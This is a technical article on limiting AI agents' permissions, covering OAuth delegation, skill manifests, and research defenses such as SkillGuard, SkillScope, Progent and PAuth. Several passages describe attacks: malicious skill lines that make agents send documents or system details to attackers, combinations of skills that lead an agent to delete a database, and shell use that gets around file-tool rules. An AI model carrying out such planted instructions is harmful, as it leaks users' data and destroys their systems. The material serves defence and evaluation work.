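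An `act` claim with only a name can't do this. But a signature only proves who described the agent, and the description may still be inaccurate. The credential would probably help most between organizations that don't know each other's agents. At Dana's company, the people who run staging can already look up `ops-agent` in their own records.

South and colleagues also want to translate permissions written in ordinary language into access rules that people can audit. Dana would need this translation to turn her sentence into the two scopes in the token. Kasselman and colleagues expect it to happen in a planning step before the agent requests authorization, but their document does not cover the method. The translation is a weak point because if the planning step turns "restart checkout" into permission to manage staging, every later component will enforce the wrong limit.

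### Standards still in progress

Token exchange, resource indicators and DPoP are published standards of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that maintains OAuth. The work specific to agents is less settled, and much of it consists of Internet-Drafts, working documents that expire after six months unless somebody revises or replaces them.

*OAuth 2.0 Extension* (Thilina and Dissanayaka, 2025) was an attempt to name the agent within the authorization code flow. The application would identify the agent in a `requested_actor` parameter when it sent Dana to the authorization server, and would present the agent's own token when it redeemed the code. Dana would then know which agent she was approving, and the application wouldn't need a separate exchange. The draft expired in February 2026, and no working group had adopted it. A company could still build this, but other vendors'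 products probably wouldn't recognize the parameter.

The draft by Kasselman and colleagues has also expired, in this case because the IETF's working group on workload identity, WIMSE, adopted it and by 9 September had replaced it with draft-ietf-wimse-aims. The last version before the replacement explained how to combine existing protocols and defined no new ones, so most of its advice is already usable.

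Products may still represent delegation differently in their tokens. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, argued in April that existing specifications don't define a consistent way to represent the actor across different kinds of token. For example, Kasselman and colleagues put the agent in `client_id`, while token exchange puts it in `act`. A company that buys its authorization server and its MCP server from different vendors should test that the MCP server reads the field the authorization server fills in. MCP's own rules also depend on unfinished specifications, including a draft of OAuth 2.1 and another draft that supplies the signed statement in enterprise-managed authorization.

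In the United States, NIST is working on guidance for companies that have to assemble these pieces. Booth (2026), in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, published on 27 October, is the second post in the series that began with *Back to the Future*. It sets out ten principles, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. They include giving each agent an accountable identity of its own, keeping its access minimal and temporary, and separating what it is permitted to do from what it decides to try. More than 600 responses to the February concept paper helped shape them. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't yet fully meet every principle. It plans to demonstrate agent identity systems in company and consumer settings and then publish a practice guide. In the meantime, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent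 Identity and Authorization*, the project's page at NIST's cybersecurity center, invites comments on a rolling basis. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term that US federal agencies have had to use for AI since an executive order in September.)

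## Limiting permissions skill by skill

Dana's token has two scopes, one for reading checkout's logs and one for restarting it, and the agent can use either until the token expires. But the agent only has to read while it works out why checkout is failing. The restart at the end is a single write, and no stage involves deleting anything. One way to limit permissions to what each stage needs is to attach them to skills, which are reusable packages of instructions, and often scripts, that tell an agent how to do one kind of job.

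The Agent Skills *Specification* defines an open format for skills. A skill is a folder with a file named `SKILL.md`, which contains a name and a description, followed by instructions in ordinary prose. The folder may also contain scripts, reference documents and templates. At the start of a session, the model receives only the name and description of each skill. The application loads the full instructions once the model chooses a skill, and the other files as needed.

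A skill is a convenient unit for permissions because its author wrote it for one kind of job and an administrator can read it before any agent uses it. But it is less predictable than a program. Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, compare skills to an operating system's programs, but point out that an agent generally can't execute a skill. The model picks its tools as it works, so an administrator can't tell from the skill's text which permissions it needs and has to derive them from the job.

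### Manifests for Dana's two skills

A manifest is a machine-readable list of the permissions a skill needs. Suppose Dana's company divides her job between two skills, `diagnose-checkout` and `restart-checkout`. Their manifests could look like this, in a format based on that of SkillGuard, a research system described below, with invented names for the capabilities:

```json
{
  "skill_metadata": { "name": "diagnose-checkout", "version": "1.0" },
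  "permissions": [{
    "capability": "service.read_logs",
    "effect": "allow",
    "constraints": {
      "arguments": { "service": "checkout", "environment": "staging" }
    }
  }]
}
```

```json
{
  "skill_metadata": { "name": "restart-checkout", "version": "1.0" },
  "permissions": [{
    "capability": "service.restart",
    "effect": "confirm",
    "constraints": {
      "arguments": { "service": "checkout", "environment": "staging" }
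    }
  }]
}
```

The effect `confirm` means that Dana has to approve the restart when the agent attempts it. Neither manifest mentions secrets, production or storage volumes. Whether that omission protects orders-db depends on how the host, the application that runs the agent, uses the list:

| The host treats the list as | Restarting checkout, which is on the list | Deleting orders-db, which isn't |
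|---|---|---|
| A declaration | Follows the host's usual rules | Follows the host's usual rules |
| A pre-approval | Runs without a prompt | Follows the host's usual rules |
| A restriction | Runs, or asks Dana first | Refused |

A declaration still helps a person who is deciding whether to install the skill. Only a restriction limits the agent.

The company would probably prefer one `restart-service` skill for all 30 of its services. The shared skill's manifest couldn't restrict it to checkout, so that limit would have to come from elsewhere, such as the token or a policy generated for Dana's task.

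### What `allowed-tools` does

The Agent Skills specification defines an optional field, `allowed-tools`, as a list of tools that are "pre-approved to run", although the field's name suggests a restriction. According to the specification, the field is experimental and support for it varies between agents. Willison (2025), a software developer, called the specification "quite heavily under-specified" and quoted this field as one of his examples.

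Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, treats the field as a pre-approval. Suppose `diagnose-checkout` contains this line:

```yaml
allowed-tools: Bash(kubectl logs *)
```

According to Anthropic's *Extend Claude with skills*, listing `kubectl logs` in a skill's `allowed-tools` field lets the agent run that command without asking. It doesn't limit the agent to that command, because every other tool remains callable under the user's general settings. The agent will ask before running `kubectl delete` if those settings require a prompt, but not if the user has already approved all `kubectl` commands.

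A separate field, `disallowed-tools`, does restrict the agent by removing the tools it lists. Both fields stop applying when the user sends the next message, but the skill's instructions stay in the conversation. If Dana types "Is it up yet?", the agent still has the instructions for restarting checkout, but the skill's restriction no longer applies. A permanent ban belongs in the permission settings as a deny rule, which overrides `allowed-tools`.

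A skill can also approve its own commands. `SKILL.md` may contain shell commands that Claude Code runs before the model receives the instructions, inserting their output into the text. Claude Code never asks the user to approve these commands. Outside auto mode, in which a classifier reviews actions in place of the user, it loads the skill only if the permission rules allow every command, but the skill's own `allowed-tools` field counts as permission. Claude Code honors that field in a skill from a code repository even during a non-interactive run in a folder the user has never marked as trusted. Anthropic therefore advises users to review the field before running Claude Code in a repository. An organization can use the `allowManagedPermissionRulesOnly` setting to make Claude Code ignore the field in personal and project skills.

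GitHub's Copilot CLI, a coding agent for the terminal, also pre-approves the tools that a skill lists, as Xia, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Agent Skills*, report from a review of 36 agent systems and 51 papers. Its restriction is a command-line option that covers the whole run:

| Setting | What it does | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| `allowed-tools` in a Claude Code skill | Pre-approves the listed tools | Until the user's next message |
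| `disallowed-tools` in a Claude Code skill | Removes the listed tools | Until the user's next message |
| Deny rule in Claude Code's settings | Refuses the listed tools | Until somebody removes the rule |
| `--allow-tool` in Copilot CLI | Pre-approves the listed tools | The run |
| `--available-tools` in Copilot CLI | Removes every tool that isn't listed | The run |

Dana's manifests are meant to block everything that isn't on a list, but neither of Claude Code's skill fields does this. The closest equivalent is a line that runs the skill in a subagent, a second agent with its own tools and permissions and no access to the earlier conversation. The company could define a subagent whose only tool reads checkout's logs, and run `diagnose-checkout` in it.

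These settings mostly control tools by name, which does little to restrict an agent if one of the tools is a shell. When Xia and colleagues applied their design to two agents, Deep Agents and Hermes Agent, their checks revealed a way to use the shell to bypass the rules for file tools. Copilot CLI tries to apply its folder restrictions to shell commands by picking out words that look like file paths, but GitHub warns that this detection has limits.

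### SkillGuard: checking each call against a manifest

Pan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *SkillGuard*, built a system that turns a skill's manifest into a restriction. It runs through hooks, which are points where the host pauses to run an outside program, so the agent itself needs no changes. A session goes like this:

1. When the session starts, SkillGuard creates a list of permissions from the workspace's defaults.
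2. When the agent loads a skill, SkillGuard adds the permissions in that skill's manifest to the list.
3. Before each tool call, SkillGuard translates the tool's name into a capability. Agents use different names for the same tool, so each agent needs its own translation table.
4. SkillGuard looks for an entry on the list with that capability and with constraints that fit the call's arguments. The entry's effect then allows the call, refuses it or sends it to the user. If entries conflict, a priority number decides between them.
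5. If the call is a shell command that has passed step 4, a small read-only agent examines the command and any scripts it uses and infers what they would do. SkillGuard checks each inferred capability against the list, and blocks the command if the analysis fails.

A user who receives a prompt can allow the call once, allow it for the session or deny it. Approval for the session keeps the original constraints, so approving a restart of checkout in staging doesn't approve one in production.

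Pan and colleagues give two accounts of what happens when no entry covers a call. In their section on access control, the user decides whether to allow the call. In their section on enforcement, SkillGuard blocks it, as it did in their experiments. If the decision is left to Dana, she could let the agent delete orders-db by clicking the wrong button, which blocking the call would prevent.

Without step 5, permission to run shell commands would allow an agent to do nearly anything. In one test, an attacker added a line to a document-editing skill telling the agent to run `file_backup.py`, a script that sends the document to the attacker's server. The small agent found that the script needed to post data to the web. The manifest didn't list that capability, so SkillGuard blocked it. But part of the enforcement then depends on a model's reading of a script that an attacker may have written to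 mislead it.

To test SkillGuard, Pan and colleagues took 50 skills from SkillInject, a public collection that pairs safe skills with versions containing a malicious instruction. In the "contextual" versions the instruction resembles an ordinary step of the work, and in the "obvious" ones it stands out. Two of the researchers wrote manifests from the safe versions. The baseline was the same agent without SkillGuard, and the study included no competing defense. Each cell gives the result without SkillGuard, then with it:

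| Agent and model | Contextual attacks that succeeded, of 50 | Obvious attacks that succeeded, of 50 | Legitimate tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 39 → 27 | 28 → 18 | 39 → 39 of 42 |
| Codex CLI, GPT-5.4-mini | 12 → 3 | 24 → 7 | 40 → 32 of 41 |
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2 → 1 | 3 → 2 | 29 → 29 of 41 |
| Total | 53 → 31 | 55 → 27 | 108 → 100 of 124 |

SkillGuard stopped roughly half of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. The benefit varied greatly between the models tested, which are small and no longer recent. Claude Code seldom carried out the attacks even without SkillGuard, partly because it refused them and partly because it often failed to finish complicated work.

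Pan and colleagues didn't count wrongly refused calls, so the best available measure is how many tasks the agents still completed. With SkillGuard on, Codex failed eight of the 40 tasks it had completed without it. The researchers call this decrease slight, but an engineer whose agent started failing one in five of its usual jobs might well turn SkillGuard off. The researchers suggest that such failures occur when a manifest omits something the agent needs. The two people who wrote the manifests could run each skill as they worked, and a busy author would probably leave out more.

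SkillGuard increased the agents' use of model tokens (the word fragments providers use to measure text, not access tokens) by 24.7% on average. Average running time rose from 190 to 365 seconds for Codex, which tended to make a new plan after each refusal, but fell from 338 to 193 seconds for Claude Code, which tended to stop when refused.

Many of the remaining attacks relied on permissions that the skill legitimately had. One used an email skill to forward the whole inbox to an outside address, which requires the same capabilities as sending an ordinary message. Another had the agent replace politically sensitive words in a document it was supposed to edit. Limiting the addresses a skill can send to would help with the email attack, but no list of capabilities would stop the edits.

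A manifest also needs a vocabulary for what skills do. SkillGuard's vocabulary includes 21 kinds of object, such as files, secrets and containers. In a sample of 1,260 skills from a public marketplace, it covered all but one of the 1,408 objects that the researchers marked. The list of objects is therefore nearly complete, but the operations may be too coarse for infrastructure work. For example, the closest match to restarting checkout is a general permission to manage containers.

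### SkillScope: finding actions a skill doesn't need

SkillGuard depends on a manifest that requests only the permissions the job requires. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SkillScope*, describe a way to test a skill for unnecessary actions. They found a marketplace skill called `deep-work` that tracks and charts periods of concentrated work. When a user asks for last week's chart, the skill provides it but also tells the agent to send the report to an outside Telegram account, along with details of the computer, its network settings and its command history.

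Whether an action is excessive depends on the request. Sending a report to Telegram would be fine if the user had asked for it. SkillScope therefore judges an action a in relation to a particular request p:

OverPrivileged(a, p) ⟺ Sensitive(a) ∧ (¬Authorized(a, p) ∨ Unnecessary(a, p))

Sensitive actions include reading private data, sending data out, running commands and making lasting changes. Such an action is over-privileged if the request doesn't authorize it, or if the job succeeds without it.

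To find these actions, SkillScope draws a graph of the steps in a skill's instructions and scripts. A language model compares each action with the skill's stated purpose and keeps the doubtful ones. For each doubtful action, SkillScope generates requests that should lead the agent to take it, then runs the skill twice in a sandbox, once as written and once with the action removed. A model judges whether the request authorized the action and whether the run without it still met the user's goal.

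Suppose `diagnose-checkout` included an extra step that reads checkout's secrets before its logs. If the agent runs again without that step and finds the same fault, SkillScope marks the step as unnecessary for that request. If Dana had instead asked the agent to check whether checkout's stored password was correct, the run without the step would fail. SkillScope would not mark the step in that case, because the task needs it and her request authorizes it.

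Wu and colleagues tested SkillScope and six existing scanners on 200 skills that people had labeled, half of them over-privileged. SkillScope flagged 95 of the over-privileged skills and wrongly flagged 6 of the others. The best existing scanner, MalSkills, found 86 and wrongly flagged 12, while the weakest found 14. The comparison favors SkillScope because the scanners are designed to detect malicious skills, not over-privileged ones. SkillScope had a higher error rate when judging single actions in particular tasks, wrongly flagging 33 of 230 legitimate cases, or 14%.

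The researchers then ran SkillScope on 68,312 skills from public marketplaces and flagged 6,590, almost one in ten. People checked 300 of the flagged skills and agreed with about 94% of the flags. Of all the flagged skills, 5,541 had excessive actions in their instructions and 1,498 in their code, with 449 in both, so scanning only the code would miss most of them.

SkillScope also repairs skills by adding a condition to `SKILL.md`, such as "send the report only if the user asks for it", and by splitting scripts so that the agent can run the harmless part alone. Of the 95 over-privileged skills it had detected, 13 still triggered excessive actions after the repair, and the number of individual excessive actions across tasks fell from 472 to 54. The repaired skills behaved similarly in Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Trae. Agents completed all 249 legitimate test tasks with them, compared with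 144 when the researchers deleted the flagged actions instead. The analysis and repair used about 47,000 model tokens per skill and are needed only once per version.

The repairs are still instructions, though, and Wu and colleagues found that agents sometimes overlooked a condition surrounded by complicated text. Zhou and Zhang contrast SkillScope, which changes a skill in advance, with SkillGuard, which checks capabilities while the agent works. A company could combine them by using SkillScope's results to remove needless steps, writing a manifest for what remains and having SkillGuard enforce it.

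### When two skills share a session

Permissions add up under SkillGuard. Each session has one list, and SkillGuard compares a call with that whole list, whichever skill led to the call. Leaving aside defaults, denials and Dana's own approvals, the session in her example has

P(session) = P(diagnose-checkout) ∪ P(restart-checkout)

This limits the agent to reading checkout's logs and restarting it, as she wanted. If the agent also loads the storage team's `clean-up-volumes` skill, it gains permission to delete volumes. It could then delete orders-db while following the instructions for diagnosing checkout. Claude Code's pre-approvals probably combine in the same way, since a user can start a message with up to six skills and each skill's `allowed-tools` applies for that turn.

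Taking the intersection instead would leave Dana's agent unable to do anything, because her two manifests have no permission in common. The ideal check would compare each call with the manifest of the skill that prompted it, but the host often can't tell which skill that was, because the model reads all the loaded instructions together and may act on several at once.

Text from one skill can therefore steer the agent's use of another. Pirch and colleagues examined four agents, including the widely used OpenClaw, and found that all of them put trusted and untrusted text into one shared context. Xie, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition*, tested what can happen when skills that pass review separately are used together. They studied three mechanisms, which could arise in Dana's company as follows:

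| Mechanism | Example | Xie and colleagues' result |
|---|---|---|
| Capability flow: one skill supplies a target for another | An inventory skill lists orders-db as unattached, and `clean-up-volumes` deletes it | Harm in 33.6% of trials, against almost none with single skills |
| Trust transfer: one skill's endorsement makes a risky step look safe | A security skill reports that a new skill passed its scan, and the agent installs it | Success above 96.5% on four of five models |
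| Authorization confusion: the agent takes advice for permission | An audit skill notes that a deletion "appears documented", and the agent treats it as approved | Risky approvals rose from 15.7% to 27.0% |

The trials took place in mock environments, and Xie and colleagues counted a success only if the agent changed something there, so a model that merely described a harmful step didn't count. They express the risk of one path through several skills as

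r = a × q

where a is the probability that the agent follows the path and q the probability that following it causes harm. If an agent connected the inventory to the clean-up skill in 30% of sessions and half of those ended in a lost volume, the risk would be 15%. Training and better instructions mostly reduce a. A token without permission to delete volumes reduces q to almost zero for this kind of harm, whatever the model concludes from the inventory.

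*When Safe Skills Collide* (2026) tested nine models and found that whether a risky combination of skills led to harmful calls depended more on the model than on the particular pair. Compliance with the risky request was highest in the control with no skills installed, at 17 of 18 trials. An agent with a shell can already download and run a program, so removing a skill doesn't remove the ability. *Runaway Reaction* (2026) investigates how an attacker could choose harmless-looking skills to produce a particular malicious result.

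The safest arrangement for Dana is to run the two skills in separate agents. The application can run `diagnose-checkout` in a subagent whose token has only the scope `checkout.logs.read`. When the subagent reports its findings, the application closes the subagent and requests a token with `checkout.restart` for the other skill. The agent that reads the logs therefore can't restart anything, and the agent that restarts checkout sees the report but not the logs. An instruction hidden in the logs can still influence the report, and through it the decision to restart.

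### Who writes and reviews a manifest

Pan and colleagues modeled SkillGuard on Android, where a developer lists the permissions an app needs in a manifest, the user grants the sensitive ones and the operating system enforces the result. People install skills from marketplaces much as they install apps, often without examining them, but the comparison is weaker for enforcement. Android runs each app under its own system identity, so the system can identify which app is requesting the camera. Skills in one session share an agent, a conversation and usually a credential. A skill's text can also redirect everything the agent does afterwards, whereas an app can't ordinarily change another app's purpose by displaying text. SkillGuard has a permission for bringing outside text into the conversation, but a skill with this permission can still bring in misleading text.

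It makes sense for the skill's author to write the first manifest, but someone else should approve it. Authors, like teams that set up credentials, hear about missing permissions more often than unneeded ones, and a malicious author can declare whatever the attack requires. For `restart-checkout`, the team that runs staging should approve the manifest, because it knows what a restart involves and would have to deal with a lost volume. Marketplace operators could do part of the review by running a tool such as SkillScope on each version before they publish it.

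A review covers only the version reviewed. Pan and colleagues include in their threat model a skill that is harmless at first and becomes malicious in an update. Claude Code picks up edits to personal and project skills during a session, and the agent may even make those edits itself. Claude Code's `/verify` skill, which runs an application to check that a change works, can record the steps that succeeded as a new skill for later sessions. This is useful, but an agent that can write skills can also write their `allowed-tools` fields. Dana's company should therefore keep approved skills and their manifests where the agent can't edit them. Claude Code has an administrator-controlled location for this, and a skill stored there takes precedence over a personal or project skill of the same name.

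## Narrowing a permission to a single task

The manifest for `restart-checkout` limits an agent to one service in one environment, but it applies every time an agent loads the skill. If Dana wants only one restart to finish an investigation but approves restarts for the session, the agent can restart checkout twenty times before she closes the session.

Permission for a kind of operation, such as "restart deployments", does not specify which deployment, how many times or until when. Permission for a single operation, such as "restart checkout in staging, once, within ten minutes", specifies all three. OAuth scopes are fixed labels, so the company would need a new scope for every such combination. *RFC 9396* (Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell) defines Rich Authorization Requests (RAR), an OAuth extension that uses structured objects instead.

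### A permission for one restart

With RAR, the application that runs Dana's agent could send the authorization server this list in a parameter called `authorization_details`:

```json
[{
  "type": "https://example.com/service-operation",
  "locations": ["https://ops-mcp.staging.example.com"],
  "actions": ["restart"],
  "identifier": "checkout",
  "environment": "staging",
  "max_uses": 1,
  "valid_seconds": 600
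}]
```

| Field | Meaning | Who defines the field |
|---|---|---|
| `type` | The kind of permission, which determines the other fields the object may contain | RAR, which always requires it |
| `locations` | The servers where the permission applies | RAR |
| `actions` | The operations it allows | RAR |
| `identifier` | The specific resource | RAR |
| `environment`, `max_uses`, `valid_seconds` | In staging, once, within ten minutes | Dana's company |

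RAR has two more common fields, `datatypes` for kinds of data and `privileges` for levels such as "admin". It has no common field for a limit on uses or a deadline, so the company has to define its own and should make them mandatory. The authorization server must reject an object with an unknown field, so a misspelled `max_uses` causes an error. But if the field were optional, an object that omitted it would be valid and could allow unlimited restarts.

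An object with several values in its common fields requests every combination of those values, as with scopes and services in a token exchange. If Dana wants the agent to read the cache's logs and restart checkout, the application should send two objects, because a single object would also request permission to restart the cache.

The authorization server shows Dana the request, and when she approves it, the server can replace "ten minutes" with an exact time. It then passes the approved object to the MCP server, usually inside the token, and the MCP server has to enforce every field. The MCP server needs only a clock to enforce the deadline. To enforce "once", it has to check for and record the agent's use of the permission in a single step, so that two simultaneous requests can't both succeed.

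As with scopes, translating the approved object into another credential can lose its restrictions. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, a user permits an agent to send one summary to Alice, but the mail service receives a general permission to send mail.

RAR also has no standard way to tell whether one object allows more than another, because the meaning of the fields depends on the API. For example, "write" includes reading in one API but may not in another. The company has to write its own comparison rules before its authorization server can determine whether a changed request needs Dana's consent again.

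An object also does not identify the task it serves or expire when that task ends, according to IETF's *OAuth Mission* (2026). This draft proposes a separate object for the approved task, which a company could revoke to stop the agent from getting more tokens. According to the draft, this is enough for low-risk work with narrow, short-lived tokens, but individual actions should be checked when an agent acts autonomously and the consequences are serious. A company can also keep permissions for single tasks in its own authorization system. OpenFGA's *Task-Based Authorization* shows how to record a permission such as "create a ticket in project X".

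Dana could write these permissions for a restart, but probably not for every call in an investigation, so researchers have looked for ways to derive them from the task.

### Choosing scopes to fit the task

An authorization server normally receives the scopes an application requests, but not what the user asked for. *Delegated Authorization for Agents Constrained to Semantic Task-to-Scope Matching* (El Helou, Troiani et al., 2025) proposes sending it both. A trusted proxy between Dana and the agent records her sentence and forwards it to the authorization server. When the agent requests a tool, the server uses a language model to judge whether the task calls for that tool, based on her sentence and the tool's name and description. For Dana's task, it should approve `restart_service` and refuse `delete_volume`.

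To test this, El Helou and colleagues generated tasks for 12 public MCP servers and paired them with both suitable and unsuitable tools, with most of the unsuitable ones coming from the same server as the right tool. GPT-4o was the judge. The last column below is a calculation from the published precision, recall and accuracy:

| Tools the task needs | Accuracy | Suitable requests approved | Unsuitable requests approved |
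|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96% | 99% | about 7% |
| 2 | 86% | 82% | about 10% |
| 3 | 72% | 57% | about 13% |

A task can fail if the server withholds any tool it needs, so the risk grows with the number of tools. If each of three tools has a 57% chance of approval, and the decisions are independent, the agent gets all three only 0.57³ ≈ 19% of the time and is refused at least one the other 81%. El Helou and colleagues report a similar false negative rate, 0.78, for three-tool tasks. The judge did better on a public dataset, approving 86% of suitable requests for three tools, but the tasks there spell out each step, unlike Dana's "find out why checkout is failing".

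The researchers also didn't test the judge against an attacker. They drew the unsuitable tools at random, whereas an attacker would pick one that resembles a suitable tool. The judge doesn't receive a call's arguments, so it can't distinguish a restart in staging from one in production if both use the same tool.

Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, keep language models out of the choice of scopes. The agent submits a plan, which is a list of the calls it intends to make. MiniScope looks up which scopes allow each call in the service's public documentation, then finds the cheapest set that covers the plan:

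minimize Σₛ cost(s) · xₛ, subject to Σ_{s ∈ S(c)} xₛ ≥ 1 for every call c in the plan

Here xₛ is 1 if the set includes scope s and 0 otherwise, S(c) contains the scopes that allow call c, and cost(s) is the number of API methods that s allows. Suppose Dana's agent plans to read checkout's logs and restart it. The server offers `logs.read`, which allows 4 methods, `services.restart`, which allows 2, and `services.manage`, which allows 25 and would cover both calls. MiniScope picks the first two scopes because together they allow 6 methods rather than 25. It prompts Dana to approve any scope she hasn't already allowed, and blocks calls outside the approved set.

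Zhu and colleagues tested MiniScope on invented requests for ten real applications, including Gmail and Slack. When language models, rather than MiniScope, chose the scopes, proprietary models found the smallest set 70–83% of the time and open models 20–34%. MiniScope also found six connectors for ChatGPT and Claude that requested more access than their tools needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector, for example, requested scopes covering 50 methods when 32 would have been enough.

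The study measured the burden on users but not how often MiniScope stopped attacks. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, users had to confirm between 18% and 60% of requests, depending on how cautious they were. MiniScope gives no protection within a scope, so an agent with the `services.restart` scope could restart any service.

The smallest set may not be unique. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) describes cases where either of two scopes is sufficient and neither contains the other. MiniScope chooses the scope with fewer methods, but the number of methods is a poor measure of danger. For example, it would choose a scope that allows a restart and volume deletion over one that allows a restart and five ways of reading logs. An administrator can substitute a different measure, such as one that gives deletion a very high weight.

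### Checking the arguments as well

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, check each call's arguments against a policy. For Dana's restart, the policy might contain this rule:

```
allow restart_service when service == "checkout"
                       and environment == "staging"
```

Progent blocks any call that no rule allows, and rules that forbid a call take precedence over rules that allow it. A language model writes the first policy from the user's request, before the agent has read anything an attacker could have planted. As the agent works, the model can propose a new policy, and a solver (a program that decides whether logical formulas hold) compares it with the old one. Progent applies policy P′ in place of P automatically if

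Allowed(P′) ⊆ Allowed(P)

where Allowed(P) is the set of calls that P permits. Any other change is an expansion and needs approval. If the agent discovers that checkout can't reach its cache, the model may propose a rule for reading the cache's logs, and Dana would have to approve it. Progent can make this comparison mechanically because all its policies use one rule language, which RAR objects don't.

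On AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants malicious instructions in emails, bank records and similar material, attacks succeeded 39.9% of the time against an unprotected agent and 1.0% of the time with Progent. On a second benchmark, ASB, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Agents completed about as many legitimate tasks as before. In these runs, Progent automatically approved every expansion of the policy to simulate a careless user. The first policy without updates reduced the AgentDojo rate to 2.5%. Human review of the first policy and every expansion reduced it to zero, and only 6% of updates were expansions.

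Progent's rules hold fixed values or patterns, but some tasks depend on a value that nobody knows yet. Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond OAuth*, give the example of paying a quarter of a credit card balance if the balance is over $1,000. A RAR object can't contain the amount until the agent has looked up the balance, so the user would have to approve the payment separately. Their system, PAuth, authorizes the calculation instead. Suppose Dana writes, "If the monitor reports that checkout is failing in staging, restart it." PAuth would handle the request as follows:

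1. Dana signs the sentence, and a proxy sends it to each server involved.
2. A language model at each server translates the sentence into a short program in a restricted form of Python. The server never runs this program. If the model can't produce a valid one after two retries, the server authorizes nothing.
3. Ordinary code extracts a description of each call the server should expect, which Sharma and colleagues call a slice. The operations server's slice allows `restart("checkout", "staging")` only if the monitoring server has reported the status "failing".
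4. The agent asks the monitoring server for checkout's status and receives it in a signed envelope, which also records the call that produced it.
5. The agent requests the restart, with the envelope attached. The operations server checks the signature, the condition and the arguments. If anything doesn't match the slice, it asks Dana.

A compromised agent can't invent a failure to justify a restart, because it can't forge the monitoring server's signature.

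Sharma and colleagues tested PAuth on 100 tasks, along with 634 calls that deviated from them by changing an argument, using another tool or skipping a condition. PAuth stopped all 634. As originally worded, 71 of the tasks ran without any question to the user. The other 29 were vague or relied on outside text, such as a request to add a new colleague to "the necessary channels". After the researchers added the missing details, all 100 ran without a question.

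The rewriting moves part of the problem outside the test, because somebody still has to find out which channels are necessary. That requires permission to read, and the answer may come from text that an attacker controls. PAuth lets the agent look up such details first, but the user must then review the rewritten task before signing it. PAuth's matching procedure also doesn't count uses, so Dana's server would still need its own record to enforce "once".

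### What a defense would have allowed

An attack success rate covers only the calls that an agent actually attempts. If the model ignores a planted instruction, the defense never has to judge the harmful call. Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ajar*, the same four researchers who built PAuth, therefore test defenses on calls that no agent made. Ajar takes AgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks, generates both calls they need and calls they don't, and asks the defense about each. It weights each unneeded call by its potential harm, from 1 for a reversible read to 27 for an irreversible action that affects money or other people:

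leakage = weight of the unneeded calls allowed ÷ weight of all unneeded calls offered

In one task, the agent reads a landlord's notice and raises a standing rent payment to 1,200. Progent allowed that amount but also allowed 0 and 0.01, regardless of which of two models wrote its policy. CaMeL, which tracks where data comes from, refused every amount, including the correct one. A classifier that looks at each call separately judged every amount correctly. Progent can therefore have a low attack rate even when its policies are loose, and a different attack might exploit them.

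Similarly tight defenses can allow different amounts of useful work. Two of the five defenses had nearly equal leakage, but one completed 37 percentage points more of the ordinary tasks. The exact scores are somewhat uncertain because AgentDojo's own checks confirm only 27% of Ajar's labels, and the rest depend on Ajar's rules. Surapani and colleagues recommend that evaluations also report false denials, delays and the burden on users, since a defense can always reduce attacks by refusing more.

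### When a model writes the permission

Each method depends on some parts of the system working correctly:

| Method | What has to be trusted |
|---|---|
| Semantic matching | The proxy that records the task, the authorization server's model and the tool descriptions |
| MiniScope | The scope documentation, the services' behavior and the user's approvals |
| Progent | The user's request, the model that writes the policy and whoever approves expansions |
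| PAuth | The user's review of each task, the interface that displays it, each server's model and each server's own data |

In all of these except MiniScope, a model turns the task into permissions, so a misreading of the task can produce a wrong permission. MiniScope's calculation is exact, but the plan comes from the agent. If the plan includes deleting orders-db, MiniScope finds the smallest scope that allows the deletion and asks Dana to approve it.

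Sharma and colleagues argue that a model's errors in PAuth would mostly cause unnecessary questions. PAuth refuses whatever its rules don't allow, so a mistaken rule does harm only if it matches a harmful call. They consider this very unlikely because there are so many possible account numbers, amounts and dates. The argument is weaker for infrastructure. Dana's company has only two environments, so a model that gets the environment wrong would write a rule for production. The agent's own model might misread an ambiguous sentence in the same way and request the call that the mistaken rule allows.

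Limits that the model can't change offer better protection. Under the intersection rule, an action must be in all three sets: U for the user, A for the agent and T for the task. If a model writes T′ instead of T, the agent's excess permissions are

(T′ \ T) ∩ U ∩ A

that is, the actions wrongly included in T′ that the user and the agent are both otherwise allowed to take. If A excludes production, a rule that mistakenly names production has no effect. But when Dana shares an agent with the storage team, A includes deleting volumes, and a mistake in T′ could expose orders-db. The company could add a fixed rule against deletion for every task that doesn't come from the storage team. Progent supports fixed rules and applies them before the model's, so the model can't override them.

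### Read widely, write narrowly

Checkout is failing because its cache has run out of disk space, but nobody knows this when Dana's agent starts work. The agent may never find the cause if it can read only checkout's logs, but with full access to staging it can delete orders-db.

One response is to set the limit before the agent starts work. CapScope, the system in *Authority Is Not a String* (2026), has a model predict the permissions a coding task will need before any repository text or tool output is available. That prediction limits the agent for the whole task, so planted text can't change the limit, but neither can a legitimate discovery that the task needs another permission. Progent lets such discoveries change the policy, but somebody then has to distinguish them from attacks, which may arrive in the same log or email.

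Zhou and Zhang suggest granting permission in stages. The agent first gets limited permission to explore, then looks for a plan that fits within the permissions it has, and asks separately for anything more. For Dana, the stages might be:

| Stage | Permission | When it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Investigate | Read the logs and status of any service in staging, but no secrets | When the agent proposes a repair, or after 30 minutes |
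| Repair | Restart checkout in staging | After one restart, or after ten minutes |
| Confirm | Read checkout's logs | After five minutes |

The first stage's permission can be broad because an unnecessary read in staging usually does little harm. In Ajar's weighting, 27 such reads count as much as one irreversible action that affects other people. But logs can contain customers' data and planted instructions, so the agent should have no way to send anything outside the company while it investigates. Each new permission should replace the previous one, because otherwise permissions accumulate, as scopes do in MCP's step-up authorization.

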